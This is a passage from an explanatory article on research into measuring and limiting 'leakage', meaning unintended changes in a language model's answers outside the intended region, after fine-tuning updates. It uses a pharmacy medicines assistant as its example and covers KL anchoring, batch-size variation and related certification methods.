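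Ten fine-tuned models published by other developers showed a similar pattern. They differed from the original models on 6–14% of decisions, while overall accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points. One model, adapted to Russian, differed from its original on 14.1% of decisions on English questions.

### Anchoring an update to the old model

Anchoring gives the developer a way to reduce leakage during training. Alongside the new examples, the developer shows the model ordinary questions without answers and penalises it for moving away from the old model's probabilities:

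training loss = loss on the new examples + β × average KL(old model, new model).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is similar to the self-distillation that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect known facts.

It should work because the decision can change only if KL is at least g²/2, where g is the gap between the old model's probabilities for its first and second choices. If an answer has a probability of 60% and the runner-up has 30%, the gap is 0.3, so the answer cannot change while KL stays below 0.045. Across 256 trained versions, those with higher average KL outside the region almost always leaked more (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

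All six combinations in the table passed a 5% limit after anchoring, though some needed a stronger penalty than the one shown. Passing took between 200 and 1,750 unlabelled questions, in an order fixed beforehand. The results also held on a separate set of questions that Usama and Qadir kept back until the end, and on Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Anchored versions of a Mistral model failed in most question orders.

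The method preserved the large change in news filing but reduced Qwen's small improvement in medicine from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. The anchoring questions also had to match the format of the questions in use, since anchoring on general chat text left leakage between 8.4% and 30.0%.

Average leakage can be low even when one subject is badly affected. In another experiment, Usama and Qadir trained the models to accept 400 deliberately false statements. Even with anchoring, this training changed 89–90% of decisions in one group of questions about other people, places and things, although overall leakage was only 5.3% in Qwen and 7.3% in Llama. A pharmacy that updates its advice on lisinopril should therefore measure leakage separately for similar drugs such as ramipril.

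### Why chat can't be certified this way

The batch size (the number of requests a provider processes together) causes small numerical shifts. These changed only 0.4–1.2% of decisions in multiple-choice questions, but they matter more for the pharmacy's assistant because it writes sentences, and one different word early in a long reply can lead to a different answer.

Usama and Qadir gave the models 2,000 ordinary chat prompts. Another language model judged whether two replies had the same substance, ignoring wording and minor details. The table shows the share of replies whose substance changed.

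| Version compared with the original | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different batch size | 21.4% | 11.4% |
| Same model with tiny random changes to its weights | 23.2% | 27.6% |
| Medical update, ordinary training | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| Medical update, strongly anchored | 24.3% | 31.9% |

Anchoring removed most of the extra change, but no version could meet a limit of 5% or even 10%. The original model couldn't either when run with a different batch size. Nobody compared the judging model with human judges, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Software that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch would remove one source of variation. A certifier could also limit the change an update causes beyond ordinary variation, but Usama and Qadir leave that for future work.

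Results are more promising for narrower written answers. When the models wrote out their answers to multiple-choice questions, anchored updates changed 1.6–3.4% of them, and five of the six updates passed the main test at a 5% limit. Short factual answers fell in between. Anchored updates changed the substance of 8.7–26.4% of them, compared with about 5% for a change in batch size.

### Unchanged answers can still be false

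Leakage also measures change, not truth. If the old model gave the wrong dose and the new model repeats it, leakage is zero. If the new model corrects the dose outside the declared region, the correction counts as leakage.

The two quantities are still connected. As long as the facts stay the same, a true answer can become false only if it changes. Let F_in be the new version's falsehood rate inside the region, which the laboratory has to test again, and F_out the old version's rate outside it. Then

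new F ≤ m × F_in + (1 − m) × (F_out + λ).

Suppose 10% of questions are in the region, F_in is 1%, F_out is 0.5% and the update has passed a 5% leakage limit. The formula guarantees only that F is at most 0.1% + 0.9 × 5.5%, or about 5.1%. To keep F within a limit of 1%, leakage would have to be at most 0.5%. Usama and Qadir consider limits much below 1% unachievable for now, because changing the batch size alone causes about 1% leakage. A leakage certificate could therefore help extend a truthfulness certificate with a limit of several per cent, but not one with a limit as strict as a medicines assistant needs.

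### Checking only the answers that changed

Two other methods from 2026 use judgements of right and wrong, so they come closer to measuring truthfulness. Usama and Qadir describe both as concurrent with their own work.

| Method | What it measures | Who has to judge answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared regions | Changed decisions outside the region | Nobody | Change isn't the same as error |
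| DISCERN, by Balachandran | Changed decisions on all questions | Someone, but only where the two models disagree | Without judgements, it passes only updates that change very little |
| Slice-wise tests, by Zhang and colleagues | Whether the new version is worse in each group of questions | Someone, in every group | Each group needs its own judged answers |

DISCERN's division of labour would suit a truthfulness laboratory. When two versions give the same answer, it is equally true in both, so only the answers that differ affect the difference in F. If 5% of 3,000 answers changed, a pharmacist would have to judge 150 pairs of answers, not 3,000 new ones. Even if a fifth changed in substance, as in Qwen's chat, the pharmacist would have 600 pairs to judge. This relies on software to spot every change that matters, including a single altered digit in a dose, and the updated estimate of F is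 still only as reliable as the original.

Testing each subject separately would show whether an update that improved the average score had made answers about children's doses worse. With twenty subjects and 300 judged answers in each, the pharmacy would need 6,000 judgements, so it would probably test separately only the few subjects where an error could injure someone.

Zhang and colleagues' method can also fall back on the old model. The pharmacy chain could likewise send only questions about blood-pressure drugs to the new version and everything else to the certified one. Leakage would then be zero by design. When Usama and Qadir tried this, the software that sorted the questions identified only 63–77% of those meant for the update, and 10–25% of the intended improvement was lost. The chain would also have to keep two models running, and some customers asking about blood pressure would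 still get the old advice.
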